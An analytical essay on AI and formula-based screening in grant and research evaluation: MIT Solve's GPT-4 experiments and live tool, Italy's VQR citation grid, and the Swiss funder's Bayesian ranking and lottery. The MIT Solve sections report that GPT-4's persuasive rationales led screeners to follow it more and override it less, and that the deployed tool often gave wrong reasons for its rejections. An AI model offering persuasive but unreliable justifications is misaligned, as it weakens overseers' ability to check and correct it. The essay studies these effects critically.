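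Lane and colleagues conclude that AI affected experts and non-experts alike. Their results broadly support this, with one clear exception. When GPT-4 recommended passing an entry and gave a rationale, the pass rate rose by 16 points among non-experts but only 3 among experts.

For subjective failures, the estimates also hint at a difference between experts and non-experts. A bare recommendation raised rejections by 12 points among experts and 23 among non-experts, and a recommendation with a rationale raised them by 27 and 34. Neither gap is statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real one. This may be why Wagh and Hanna wrote in *The Future of Grant-Making*, an early account for MIT Solve, that seasoned reviewers used the AI more selectively. Even if they did, the rationale was no less persuasive to them. Adding it raised rejections by a further 14 points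 among experts and 11 among non-experts.

The researchers also recorded mouse clicks, for everyone except MIT Solve's own staff, as a rough measure of how closely a screener examined an entry. They report that closer engagement was associated with more overrides when GPT-4 had failed an entry on objective criteria and given a rationale, but with fewer when it had failed an entry on subjective criteria without a rationale.

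The first of these findings is a comparison with screeners who had no advice, and those screeners passed entries much less often when they clicked more. On the published coefficients for objective failures, doubling the clicks went with a pass rate 27 points lower among screeners without advice and 8 points lower among those with a rationale. Among screeners who saw a rationale, those who clicked more therefore did not override it more often than those who clicked less. Their decisions were only closer to what unadvised screeners with the same number of clicks would have decided.

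The second finding is better supported. On subjective criteria, when the AI recommended rejection without an explanation, doubling the clicks was associated with a pass rate about 22 percentage points lower, compared with 7 points lower when screeners had no AI advice. Perhaps these screeners looked for flaws that would explain the AI's recommendation and found them, much as reviewers in the microbe experiment found faults after seeing invented low scores. But the experiment did not randomize clicks, so screeners who already disliked an entry may have clicked more to find a reason to reject it.

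### From an advantage to a paradox

The 2024 paper did not settle whether written rationales were an advantage. It mainly advised evaluators to acquire "AI interaction expertise", meaning skill at questioning and using a machine's output. Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) gave the same advice in a conference paper with the same title.

A year later, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) retitled the paper *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They analysed the same 3,002 decisions but led with how often screeners agreed with the AI, rather than how often they failed an entry. They reported a 19% increase in agreement, which must mean percentage points, since the earlier paper shows agreement rising from 54% without advice to 73% with a bare recommendation and 75% with a rationale. The paradox was that explanations, which are supposed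 to help people check the AI, made them follow it more. The researchers traced the effect to how persuasive a rationale was and how consistent GPT-4 had been across the five criteria, and suggested that screeners took a coherent story as a sign of a sound verdict.

A coherent rationale is weak evidence of a sound verdict. GPT-4 generated the rationale and then the percentage in one continuous text, so the rationale could influence the percentage, but it did not record the computation that produced either. Lane and colleagues call the result a narrative for this reason.

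The authors' conclusion about decision quality has changed with each version. In 2024 they wrote that screeners given recommendations without rationales selected better entries than either of the other groups. In 2025 they reported that both AI groups had outperformed unaided screeners and that rationales added no further benefit. By 2026, according to Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, they had concluded that recommendations improve decisions only when given without rationales.

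The figures in the 2024 appendix best fit the 2025 wording. They compare MIT Solve judges' scores for the entries that each group of screeners passed with their scores for the entries it failed. For innovativeness, the passed entries scored 0.15 points higher when screeners had no advice, 0.37 higher with a recommendation alone and 0.31 higher with a recommendation and a rationale. For feasibility, the differences were 0.26, 0.42 and 0.44. Both kinds of advice helped, but with standard errors of about 0.05, the differences between them are too small to show which helped more. The less favourable verdict of 2026 may come from a change of benchmark. The new version classifies decisions as right or wrong by the judgement of four human experts, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone.

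The appendix gives no such figures for the entries GPT-4 would have selected by itself. It shows that people chose better with GPT-4's help than without it, but not whether they chose better than GPT-4 would have alone, which matters a great deal for human review.

### Overrides that correct the machine

In the 2026 version, an override is "productive" when a person rightly rejects a flawed recommendation. Wright reports that, in the authors' analysis, rationales suppressed such overrides because people read the persuasive text instead of checking the entry. As a result, people rejected more entries that the experts would have advanced (false rejections). Okoone adds that fewer weak entries got through.

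Charles Ayoubi, a co-author, gave the override rates in *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, a podcast from ESSEC Knowledge at his business school. When GPT-4 rejected entries that experts rated highly, screeners overrode it 80% of the time if they saw only its recommendation and 40% of the time if they also saw a rationale.

By comparison, the 2024 paper reports that screeners overrode about 40% of all GPT-4's rejections when they saw only the recommendation and 35% when they also saw a rationale. Without a rationale, they rescued highly rated entries about twice as often as the average rejected entry, but with one, they rescued them hardly more often than average. A funder that monitored only its override rate would have missed nearly all of this shift away from the entries that deserved rescuing.

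The same comparison suggests that the finding depends on very few entries. If rationales did not make people override correct rejections more often, a 40-point fall among the wrongly rejected entries is consistent with a 5-point fall overall only if those entries were at most three or four of the 28 rejections. This is a rough calculation from rounded figures in two accounts of the study, but it is a reason to treat the halving as a warning rather than an estimate of what another funder would see.

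The experiment's benchmark was expert ratings, which are an uncertain standard, rather than which ventures later succeeded. In the 2024 version, the benchmark was the average score from MIT Solve judges, who each rated six entries and came from the same circle as many of the expert screeners. The later version used four experts. If each was as reliable as a single reviewer at the Austrian Science Fund, their average rating would have a reliability of only 0.58. In that case, some of GPT-4's apparent mistakes were probably the panel's, since GPT-4 would seem wrong to reject an entry that the four experts happened to overrate.

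Screeners were randomly assigned to read rationales or not, and the panel's errors were the same for both groups, so an unreliable panel cannot by itself explain why rationales changed screeners' behaviour. The trial is therefore good evidence that rationales can draw screeners away from expert opinion and towards the AI's recommendations, but much weaker evidence that the rejected ventures were good.

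Two-thirds of the 228 participants were students or recent graduates, but Wright and Okoone both describe them all as experienced evaluators, which would make the finding more worrying for funders.

### Explanations people can check

Experiments on tasks with known answers can measure accuracy, which was not possible with the panel, but their findings on explanations conflict. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations of varying persuasiveness in a large experiment on classification tasks. Regardless of their persuasiveness, the explanations made no meaningful difference to accuracy compared with showing the AI's prediction alone. In exploratory analyses, the more persuasive explanations may have made people worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, which is similar to what Ayoubi described.

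*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the opposite on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, and those who also saw its explanation were right 72.5% of the time. The explanation made them more likely to accept correct answers and also to recover from wrong ones, which they did in 47.5% of cases, against 27.5% without it.

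The difference probably arises because some explanations are easier to check than others. The LSAT tests reasoning about a short text, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the question and may notice a bad argument. She has no similar way to check a claim that a health venture is not worth a reviewer's time. If this is right, a funder has more reason to show a rationale for "the budget omits staff costs" than for "the idea lacks ambition". The MIT Solve trial only partly supports this, because rationales brought no measurable benefit on its objective criteria either.

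### Live use in 2025

MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes the organisation's use of an AI screening tool in its real competitions the following year. The tool, developed with Harvard Business School and the University of Washington, gave each application a probability of passing and sorted it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff decided only the applications marked "To Review", whereas in the trial a person had made every decision and could override any recommendation. The tool's "Pass" and "Fail" results stood unless someone checked them later.

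Staff rejected 73% of the "To Review" applications in health, 72% in learning, 65% in climate and 59% in economic prosperity. Only 3% of this group reached the semi-finals, and under 1% became finalists or winners. MIT Solve infers that it could change the cut-offs so that people have fewer applications to read. On these figures, if the tool had rejected the whole group, staff would not have had to read any of it, but MIT Solve would have lost about three semi-finalists per hundred applications. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how many semi-finalists came from the applications the tool passed automatically, which MIT Solve does not report.

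MIT Solve also reports that the applications staff advanced had a higher average probability than those they rejected, and takes this as strong alignment between human and machine. The difference in averages shows only that the probabilities and the staff's decisions were related. MIT Solve does not say whether staff could see the probabilities while deciding. If they could, part of the relation may come from the probabilities influencing their decisions.

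To check the automatic decisions, staff audited 80 applications that the tool had passed or failed, and agreed with it on 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed applications that staff would have failed. These errors led at worst to wasted reviews. In the other two, the tool had failed applications that staff would have passed. On a second look, staff decided that the tool had been right about one, and that the other should have passed the screen but would not have reached the semi-finals.

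The audit found one false rejection in 80, but MIT Solve does not say how many of the 80 were rejections, which is the total needed to calculate the rate of false rejection. If 40 were, one error would be compatible with a true rate as high as 13%. The second look also appears to have covered only cases where staff and the tool disagreed, so it could show that the tool had been right in a case that looked like a mistake, but it could not find mistakes that both had made.

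The tool's reasons for rejecting applications were much less reliable. In 53% of the cases where staff and the tool both rejected an application, staff thought at least one of the tool's stated reasons was wrong. A comparison of the decisions alone would have shown these cases as agreement.

The wrong reasons were most often about how well the idea fitted the challenge or how it used technology. The 2024 trial had classed these two criteria and one other as objective, and Lane and colleagues had suggested that a model might use all three to filter applications before people saw them. Wagh and Hanna had also called AI most reliable for basic eligibility and alignment with funding priorities. The tool's longer written rationales were somewhat better than its listed reasons. Staff judged 63% of them clear and accurate enough to send to applicants, but MIT Solve decided that it was not yet ready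 to send them.

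## Italy's research assessment and its citation algorithm

MIT Solve's tool settled the clear cases and left the rest to staff. More than a decade earlier, Italy had divided the work between a formula and experts in much the same way, in a government assessment that influences how public money is distributed. The formula graded published papers rather than proposals, but it is relevant to grant review because the assessment shows how experts treated its scores and how the agency in charge tried to prove that they could replace expert judgment.

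The Valutazione della Qualità della Ricerca (VQR, "evaluation of research quality") is a periodic assessment of Italian universities and public research institutes, run by the public agency ANVUR. The first VQR covered work from 2004 to 2010, and ANVUR published the results in July 2013. University researchers normally submitted three outputs each, and 450 experts on 14 subject panels oversaw the grading of about 185,000 outputs. The average grades help determine the performance-related part of universities' block funding. After the 2015–2019 round, the ministry used the results to distribute 80% of that part, according to ANVUR's *Valutazione della Qualità della Ricerca 2015-2019* (2022).

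### Sixteen cells

The ministry defined four quality classes by an output's supposed place in world research. The top 20% earned an A and 1 point, the next 20% a B and 0.8, the next 10% a C and 0.5, and the bottom half a D and 0. Baccini and De Nicolao (2015), in *Do they agree?*, describe how the panels for the natural sciences, medicine and engineering applied these classes to journal articles. The panels ranked each article's citations against those of articles worldwide in the same subject and year, and ranked its journal by impact factor, the average number of recent citations per article in the journal. They cut both rankings at the same percentiles, which gave a grid of 16 cells from four citation classes and four journal classes. The panels themselves assigned each cell either a quality class or the letters IR, for informed peer review, and they used at least 48 different grids.

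Suppose a biology paper was in the top 20% for citations and its journal was in the top 20% for impact factor. Because the two measures agreed, the paper automatically received an A and 1 point, and no reviewer had to read it. A second paper had hardly any citations but appeared in a journal with an above-average impact factor. Its cell was marked IR, for "informed review", so the panel sent it to two anonymous reviewers. The review was "informed" because they received the citation count and impact factor along with the paper's details, and had to consider all of this in their grade.

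The grid therefore sent papers to reviewers when their two numbers conflicted, but a grade could also be wrong when the numbers agreed. If an important paper appeared in an obscure journal and nobody noticed it, both numbers were low and the paper scored zero. Reviewers could not override clear grades because they never saw those papers.

Reviewers' grades were lower on average than the grid's. Reviewers may have been harsher, or the work they saw may have been weaker, since they also graded books and articles in unindexed journals. Baccini and De Nicolao point out that nobody can separate the two explanations. If reviewers graded work of equal quality 0.2 points lower than the grid would, a department with 40% of its outputs sent to reviewers would average 0.06 points less than an equally good department with 10%.

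### ANVUR's test

ANVUR wanted to show that the two methods gave similar grades. It drew a random sample of 9,199 from the 99,005 articles submitted in the fields that used citation or journal indicators, had two referees review each one, and compared the resulting class with the one from the formula. It had to drop many articles because their citation and journal indicators conflicted and the formula gave them no class to compare. Outside economics, the test therefore provides little evidence about the papers on which citations and journal prestige disagreed most.

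Two graders will sometimes agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In economics and statistics, the two methods put 311 of 590 articles (53%) in the same class. Given how many articles each method put in each class, chance alone would have produced 25% agreement, so kappa is (0.53 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.37.

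This simple version treats a B instead of an A as just as serious as a D instead of an A. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed disagreement / average disagreement expected by chance)

With linear weights, a difference of one class counts as a third of a full disagreement, two classes as two-thirds and three classes as a full disagreement. Economics scores 0.54 on this measure, so the disagreements there were mostly smaller than chance would produce. The other fields scored far lower.

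| Field | Articles sampled | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Economics and statistics | 590 | 0.54 |
| Biology | 1,310 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics and informatics | 631 | 0.32 |
| Medicine | 1,984 | 0.30 |
| Earth sciences | 458 | 0.28 |
| Agricultural and veterinary sciences | 532 | 0.28 |
| Physics | 1,412 | 0.23 |
| Chemistry | 927 | 0.22 |
| Civil engineering and architecture | 225 | 0.20 |
| Industrial and information engineering | 1,130 | 0.16 |
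| All fields | 9,199 | 0.32 |

ANVUR called the agreement "more than adequate" and said it fully justified using both methods. Baccini and De Nicolao checked the figures against five published guides to interpreting kappa. A value of 0.32 is rated fair, poor or unacceptable, depending on the guide. These labels are conventions, and even the 0.54 in economics is poor under one guide, but none of the five would justify calling 0.16 "adequate".

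Reviewers also disagree with each other, so a low kappa does not show that the formula was wrong. In economics, the two referees chose the same class for only 264 of the 590 articles. ANVUR repeated the test in the next round and made a similar argument, reporting that reviewers and indicators always agreed better than the two reviewers did with each other.

That standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because the reviewers' final grade combines two opinions and is more reliable than either. If single reviewers had a reliability of 0.26, as at the Austrian Science Fund, an indicator would need a correlation of only about 0.40 with the quality they were trying to judge to agree with their average as well as they agreed with each other.

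ANVUR could also argue that errors on single papers might cancel out across an institution. Traag and Waltman had made this argument about the British assessment. Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao (2018), in *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review*, accept that errors may cancel out if the two methods are spread evenly across institutions. But Italian departments differed in how much of their work went to reviewers, so a systematic gap between the methods would not cancel out.

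### The dispute over economics

The economics and statistics panel used its own journal ranking instead of a grid, and gave every article the class of its journal. Bertocchi, Gambardella and colleagues (2015), in *Bibliometric evaluation vs. informed peer review*, analysed the panel's 590 test articles and found "fair to good agreement" and no statistical bias between the methods. The class totals give similar average grades, 0.56 from the journal ranking and 0.54 from the reviewers. Bertocchi and colleagues concluded that agencies "could feel confident about using bibliometric evaluations". Their more cautious policy article, CEPR's *Assessing Italian research quality*, advises against relying on indicators alone and suggests them as a cheaper way to monitor research between full assessments.

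Baccini and De Nicolao argue that the high agreement in economics came from the way the panel ran the test. They show that the result lies outside the range predicted from the other nine fields, so it is unlikely to be luck. They also identify several differences in procedure. Referees in economics received the panel's list of journals and their classes, so they knew the grade with which theirs would be compared. They could also work out that they were taking part in a test, because the panel sent no other journal articles for review. The panel members who chose the referees had the same information. The sample may also have included articles whose authors had asked for peer review.

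Baccini and De Nicolao consider the most serious difference to be who set the final grade. In other fields, they write, a formula combined the two referees' scores. In economics, two panel members settled the grade, using the referees' reports as information, and the panel had also drawn up the journal ranking. They estimate that panel members decided at least the 326 grades, out of 590, on which the referees had disagreed.

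The later paper by Baccini and colleagues describes such meetings of panel members as the normal way of settling a reviewed grade, which suggests that economics was less exceptional in this respect than the earlier paper claimed. Knowing about the test also does not seem to be enough to produce high agreement. ANVUR ran its second test after the 2011–2014 assessment had finished, so all the referees knew what it was for, yet Baccini and colleagues still found at most weak agreement in the sciences and engineering. The more plausible explanations are therefore the referees' knowledge of the journal's class and the panel's role in judging its own ranking.

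Economists may also agree more than other researchers about which journals are good. Baccini and De Nicolao reject this explanation because economists have argued bitterly about research evaluation, but people can do that and still mostly agree on the leading journals. Neither side can easily explain the result for economic history, which came under the same panel and much the same procedure but had a kappa of only 0.32. However, the sample of 37 articles is too small to settle the matter.

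### Agreement after seeing the indicators

Reviewers' agreement with a score is evidence for it only if they judged the papers independently of the score. Suppose reviewers' opinions of papers were unrelated to citations, but each reviewer then moved their rating a third of the way towards the citation indicator. If opinions and the indicator vary equally widely, the final ratings will have a correlation of 0.45 with the indicator. An agency that saw only the final ratings might conclude that citations are a fair substitute for expert judgement, even though all of the agreement came from showing reviewers the indicator.

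All the fields in ANVUR's test had this problem to some degree, because referees in every field received citation data. It was probably milder outside economics, because referees in other fields would have needed the right grid and the citation thresholds, which ANVUR never published, to work out an article's class.

Showing reviewers the indicators normally raises their agreement with the grid, so the 0.54 in economics could reflect shared judgement, the indicators' influence, or both. The low values elsewhere are more informative, because reviewers saw the indicators and still agreed with the grid only slightly more than they would have by chance. They would probably have agreed even less without the indicators, unless many reviewers deliberately graded against them.

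ANVUR could have separated the referees' own judgement from the influence of the indicators by withholding the indicators from a random half of the referees, but it did this in neither test. The second test followed the same review rules as the assessment. Some referees refused to take part in it, and ANVUR did not account for the missing reviews in its calculations. ANVUR released the raw data from both tests in April 2019, five years after Baccini and De Nicolao first asked for the data from the first test.

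### From the grid to expert judgement

The 2011–2014 round kept a revised grid. *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* (2020), a paper with two ANVUR-affiliated authors, describes how articles with contrasting indicators still went to reviewers. In the 2015–2019 round, ANVUR switched to informed peer review for all outputs in fields that used indicators, and ordinary peer review elsewhere. Experts were now responsible for every grade, but according to ANVUR's later account, citations and journal impact were still used to assign a provisional class where a panel considered this appropriate. This was the first round in which experts could have overridden a clear grade from the indicators.

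They may not have used that power much. In *The 2015–2019 VQR, Italy’s Third National Research Assessment*, D'Angelo (2024) calculated that each reviewer in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine evaluated 600 outputs on average. The panels worked for about 15 months, so each reviewer had roughly two outputs to evaluate every working day. D'Angelo also found that a purely citation-based exercise could largely predict the official results, although the two rankings differed substantially in places.

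If hurried experts had accepted the provisional classes, one would expect predictable results, but such results do not prove that they did. D'Angelo compared overall outcomes, and experts could have raised and lowered many individual grades without moving a university far up or down the ranking.

For the latest round, covering 2020–2024, ANVUR dropped the single fixed rule for converting citations and journal impact into a quality class, according to its final report on almost 200,000 outputs, *Valutazione della Qualità della Ricerca 2020-2024* (2026). Panels in most scientific fields could still see indicators, including an article's citations, its self-citations and its journal's impact, according to slides by ANVUR (2024). Most humanities panels, along with those for law and political science, used peer review without these indicators.

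Two reviewers who did not know each other's identity first scored an output from 1 to 10 on originality, methodology and impact, and gave reasons for each score. The online platform then put them in contact and used colours to show how far apart their scores were. They could discuss the output in a chat and change their scores, but had to justify any change. If they could not agree, one of them could ask for a consensus group. A common table converted the final total into one of five classes. The highest class required at least 28.5 points out of 30.

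This procedure gives individual judgement more room than the grid did, but the workload remained heavy. ANVUR reports 373,080 reviews, of which panel members wrote about 80%, or roughly 430 for each of the 686 experts on the subject panels. The number per expert varied widely between panels, because the law panel sent 62% of its reviews to outside experts and the biology panel sent only 0.3%. In most of the fields where reviewers saw citation data, panel members did nearly all the reading themselves, so they had the most reason to save time by relying on that data.

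The grades may also make less difference to funding than they once did. In the latest round, no university's result was more than 25% below or 20% above the average, and ANVUR warns that performance-related funding could now depend mainly on universities' size. It attributes the narrower spread to a convergence in research quality, but the grading method also changed, which could explain some of it. According to the University of Camerino (Unicam, 2026), the ministry had not yet decided in June 2026 how much weight the new results would have in that year's funding.

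### How often experts departed from the indicators

The closest thing to a published rate of departure for the first round comes from ANVUR's test in economics. The reviewers and panel members could look up the class of every journal, but their grade differed from it for 279 of the 590 articles, or 47%. They lowered half of the 198 articles that the journal ranking had put in the top class and raised 37% of the 187 in the bottom class. Even so, economics was the field with the highest agreement. These departures may not have been corrections. Articles in the top class can only go down and those in the bottom class can only go up, so even random disagreement would produce movement in these directions.

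For the latest round, the chapters of ANVUR's report on the method, the review process and the history of the VQR do not give a rate at which reviewers departed from the indicators' recommendation. Such a rate would be hard to define, because the indicators have no class attached and so recommend no particular score. ANVUR could apply an old grid to the new articles and count how often the final class differed. That would measure disagreement but not the indicators' influence, since the procedure ANVUR describes does not ask reviewers for a score before they see the indicators. The platform does collect scores from before and after the two reviewers compare their views, so ANVUR has better data on how reviewers influence each other than on how citations influence them.

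## The Swiss funder's statistical ranking and lottery

Italian reviewers saw citation data before they graded a paper, but at the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), Switzerland's main public research funder, panel members discuss and grade proposals first, and a statistical model then turns their grades into a ranking. The model uses only the grades and a record of who gave each one to which proposal, not the proposals' text, CVs or citation counts. According to Technopolis Group, SNSF has also used machine learning to match reviewers to proposals, but not to judge the proposals' merit.

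The ranking is calculated only after everyone has voted, so it cannot anchor their votes. A committee then reviews the ranking and decides what to do with proposals that the model cannot clearly separate.

### From votes to a ranking

SNSF's *Guidelines for reviewers and referees* (2025) set out the procedure. In most schemes, outside experts review each proposal, and then at least two panel members, called referees, assess it and recommend a grade from 1 to 9. After discussion, every panel member votes electronically, and nobody sees the others' votes until all are in. SNSF runs the ranking after the meeting.

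A plain average can mislead when some panel members don't vote on every proposal. Suppose nine members give proposals X and Y a 7 each. The tenth usually grades one point below her colleagues. She gives X a 6 but cannot vote on Y, because she works at the applicant's university. X averages 6.9 and Y 7.0, although the panel thought equally well of both.

Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, describe a model that corrects for this. It treats each vote as a sum:

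vote = average of all votes + quality of the proposal + leaning of the voter + random error

The model estimates how strict or lenient each panel member is from all of that member's votes, so it might count a strict member's 6 as roughly a 7. It can also adjust for a generous panel when several panels share a budget. If every member votes on every proposal, a strict member lowers all the averages equally, so correcting for the strictness doesn't change the ranking.

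The model is Bayesian, which means that it starts from broad assumptions about how much proposals and voters differ and updates them with the votes. For each proposal it produces a range of plausible qualities instead of a single figure. From these ranges it calculates the probability that one proposal is better than another, and adds the probabilities up:

expected rank = 1 + the sum, over all rivals, of the probability that the rival is better

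Suppose three proposals compete. The model puts the probability that B is better than A at 0.2, that C is better than A at 0.1, and that C is better than B at 0.4. Their expected ranks are:

- A: 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3
- B: 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.2
- C: 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.5

An ordinary ranking would list A, B and C as first, second and third. The expected ranks also show that A is well ahead and that B and C are close together.

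### The group at the funding line

SNSF draws a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford. In the example, it has money for two grants, so the line is at 2.2, B's expected rank. The model also gives each proposal a 50% credible interval, which covers the middle half of its plausible ranks. If the whole interval is on one side of the line, SNSF funds or rejects the proposal. If the interval crosses the line, the proposal enters a group from which SNSF may draw the winners by lot. A's interval extends only to rank 2, short of the line, so A gets a grant. C's interval runs from 2 to 3, so B and C go into the group and compete for the second grant.

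SNSF first drew lots in a fellowship scheme for junior researchers. The present option to draw lots dates from 2021, according to SNSF's *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*. As SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker* explains, a panel or staff member takes opaque capsules containing the proposals' numbers from a clear bowl one by one, and the draw is filmed.

Heyard and colleagues call the 50% interval "a political choice" that keeps these groups small. Scientists more often use 95% intervals, which would be nearly three times as wide if the plausible ranks followed a bell curve. SNSF therefore funds some proposals over others based on differences that most researchers would call uncertain in their own work.

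The interval also reflects only the disagreement among the people who voted. If a whole panel undervalues an unusual idea, the votes agree, the interval is narrow and the low rank looks secure. Panel members hear the same two referees before they vote. If someone votes three or more points away from both referees and the reasons are not evident, the chair may ask for a justification. Panel members may move towards the referees' grades, as reviewers in the medical-school experiment moved towards their supposed colleagues' scores. If they do, their votes will be closer together than independent opinions would be, and the intervals will be too narrow.

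The votes in four project-funding panels from 2020 are consistent with this suspicion. A single vote had a reliability of 0.82 to 0.85, far higher than that of a single reviewer at the US National Science Foundation. Heyard and colleagues point out that the Swiss data included very strong and very weak proposals, on which votes vary less, but the shared discussion probably contributed too.

The model treats a lone dissenting vote as random error. A member who notices a fatal flaw has to persuade her colleagues before the vote, because her low grade will count no more than anyone else's.

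### Trials on past votes

Heyard and colleagues first applied the model to votes from two calls in 2020 to see what it would have recommended. One call was for Postdoc.Mobility fellowships, which send junior researchers abroad for two years. The panels had already settled the clearest cases and voted only on the proposals in between.

| Panel | Proposals discussed | Fellowships available | Reliability of one vote | Group for the draw |
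|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 11 | 4 | 0.33 | None |
| Social sciences | 18 | 7 | 0.40 | None |
| Biology | 18 | 8 | 0.50 | None |
| Medicine | 14 | 7 | 0.43 | 4 proposals for 2 fellowships |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 18 | 6 | 0.31 | 4 proposals for 2 fellowships |

Eight of the 79 proposals would have gone into a draw. Members of the humanities panel agreed with each other about as poorly as members of the science and technology panel, but their votes left a gap between proposals at the funding line, so no draw was needed. According to SNSF's online supplement to the paper, using the estimated qualities instead of the expected ranks would have sent two social-science proposals into a draw.

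The other call received 353 project proposals in mathematics, natural sciences and engineering and had enough money to fund 106. It also had a cluster of proposals whose intervals crossed the funding line.

Nobody knows the true order of real proposals, so Heyard and colleagues also simulated panels of ten members voting on 50 invented proposals of known quality. Some simulated voters were stricter than others, one was erratic, and some votes were missing. Over 500 runs, the average squared error in rank was 4.31 for plain averages and 3.72 for the simplest version of the model, which correspond to typical errors of 2.1 and 1.9 places. The improvement was small, even in conditions where averages should do badly.

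### Results since 2022

SNSF adopted the method for most of its schemes in 2022 and later commissioned an outside review. That review, *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (CultureBase, Different Angles and SIRIS Academic, 2024), covers 3,137 proposals that 55 panels discussed and voted on. About 8% of them entered the group for random selection, or 6% if the total includes proposals that panels settled without discussion. SNSF funded 60% of the group, and those proposals made up about 9% of all that it funded.

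| Scheme and field | Proposals discussed | Share entering the group | Share of the group funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowships, life sciences | 154 | 7% | 73% |
| Fellowships, mathematics, natural sciences and engineering | 148 | 4% | 33% |
| Fellowships, humanities and social sciences | 94 | 16% | 47% |
| Projects, life sciences | 774 | 11% | 70% |
| Projects, mathematics, natural sciences and engineering | 836 | 6% | 72% |
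| Projects, humanities and social sciences | 772 | 6% | 45% |
| All schemes, including smaller ones | 3,137 | 8% | 60% |

The evaluation does not report the number of draws, but its figures for each panel show that at most 37 of the 55 panels can have led to one. At least one proposal entered the group in 42 panels, but in five of those the group had only one proposal, which left nothing to draw.

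The evaluators also calculated what would have happened if SNSF had ranked the same proposals by simple averages and drawn lots only for exact ties at the funding line. About 93% of the proposals would have been treated the same way. Another 3.3% would have been funded outright but were placed in the lottery group, as were 3.7% that would have been rejected. Only about 0.2% switched directly between funding and rejection, some because a partner funder had rejected them.

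Correcting for strict and lenient voters therefore hardly changed which proposals won funding. The model mattered mainly because its intervals determined which proposals entered the lottery. SNSF could probably have achieved much the same result by using plain averages and drawing lots among proposals within a fixed distance of the funding line. That would be easier to explain, but it would not adapt to how much each panel disagreed.

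### What people can still change

According to SNSF's *Evaluation procedure*, its current description for applicants, a committee of the Research Council sets the funding line based on the ranking and the available money. If the line runs through a group of proposals of the same quality, the committee may draw lots or leave the whole group unfunded. Under the 2025 guidelines, the Research Council's Presiding Board then approves the decisions if the formal, budgetary and regulatory requirements are met. Neither document describes a step where anyone could move an individual proposal up or down the ranking.

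Panel members thus cannot override the algorithm once they have voted. Until then, they may choose any grade, and any member can demand that the panel discuss a proposal it would otherwise reject without discussion.

This gives members a reason to vote strategically. One member told the evaluators that people who want a proposal to win try to justify giving it a 9. The model corrects for a member who is generous to everybody, but not for one who is generous only to her favourites. If she gives them 9s and their rivals 4s, her average may look normal, but her votes will separate the proposals more than the votes of a colleague who stays between 6 and 8.

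The lottery also affects when researchers may apply again. In February, fundsforNGOs (2026) reported that SNSF would accept only one project proposal per applicant within twelve months, with limited exceptions, including for proposals affected by random selection. SNSF apparently does not want applicants to wait another year because they lost a draw.

### Deliberation and arithmetic

A minority of the panel members in the evaluation disliked the draw because they felt that a panel abdicates its responsibility when it leaves a decision to luck. The same objection applies to the model. Experts who have studied and debated the proposals ought to settle the close cases by argument, but SNSF instead applies a formula to their votes after the meeting.

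Supporters can reply that the panel has already argued and that the votes record the result. Where the votes do not separate two proposals, further debate will produce a decision, but not necessarily a better one. One Swiss panel member said that without a lottery "you are really going to invent arguments to reject". Heyard and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which two panels assessed the same proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed with a kappa of only 0.23, the same as for the average scores of the outside reviewers, so discussion had not made the results more consistent. It may still have corrected errors, which kappa does not measure, but the study gives little reason to expect that more debate would identify the better of two close proposals.

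This reasoning supports a draw among proposals that are very close, but some panel members doubted that the groups were so narrow. In interviews, several suggested that lots should decide 5–10% of grants but estimated that they currently decide 25–33%. CultureBase, Different Angles and SIRIS Academic call such concerns largely unfounded, since only 6% of all proposals entered the lottery group. However, the members were talking about the share of grants, and about 9% of grants came through the group, near the top of the range they wanted.

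Averages also hide differences between panels. In three small panels in the humanities and social sciences, with 14 to 23 proposals each, between 26% and 29% of the discussed proposals went into the lottery group. In one of these, a fellowship panel, 57% of the average scores were within half a point of the funding line. In a project panel in the same fields, only 12% were that close, and 1% of its proposals entered the lottery group. Fellowship panels settle the strongest and weakest proposals in advance, so they discuss a much smaller share of their proposals, and the ones they discuss are hard to tell apart.

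*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves that, if a funder accepts the model's probabilities, choosing deterministically is at least as good as drawing lots. In the example of three proposals, B has a 0.6 probability of being better than C, so giving B the second grant picks the better of the two 60% of the time, while a draw does so 50% of the time. The case for the lottery therefore has to rest on something outside the model, such as fairness between nearly equal proposals or a suspicion that the votes share a bias.

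The same paper shows that under SNSF's selection rule, a larger budget can reduce some proposals' chances of being funded. Adding one more grant moves the funding line, and the new line may cross the intervals of so many more proposals that the chances of those already in the lottery group fall. A small change in the estimates can also change a proposal's chances a great deal.

Panel members have found the model harder to follow than any other part of the procedure. In the evaluation's survey, 62% said they understood the Bayesian ranking very or reasonably well, compared with 96% for the referees' assessments. One member worried that a proposal suffers if a panelist with a conflict of interest cannot vote on it. The evaluators found no relation between the number of voters and the width of the intervals, but the worry is sound in principle, because losing one vote in ten makes an average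 about 5% less precise. The wider interval could move a proposal just above the funding line into the draw, or equally give one just below the line a chance.

Panel members also get little use from the intervals, because SNSF calculates them after the meeting. If members saw them earlier, they could spend their remaining time on the proposals that divided them most and then vote again. But they would then know where each proposal stood relative to the funding line, so the second vote would not be independent of the algorithm.

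## Pre-screening of proposals at the "la Caixa" Foundation and in India

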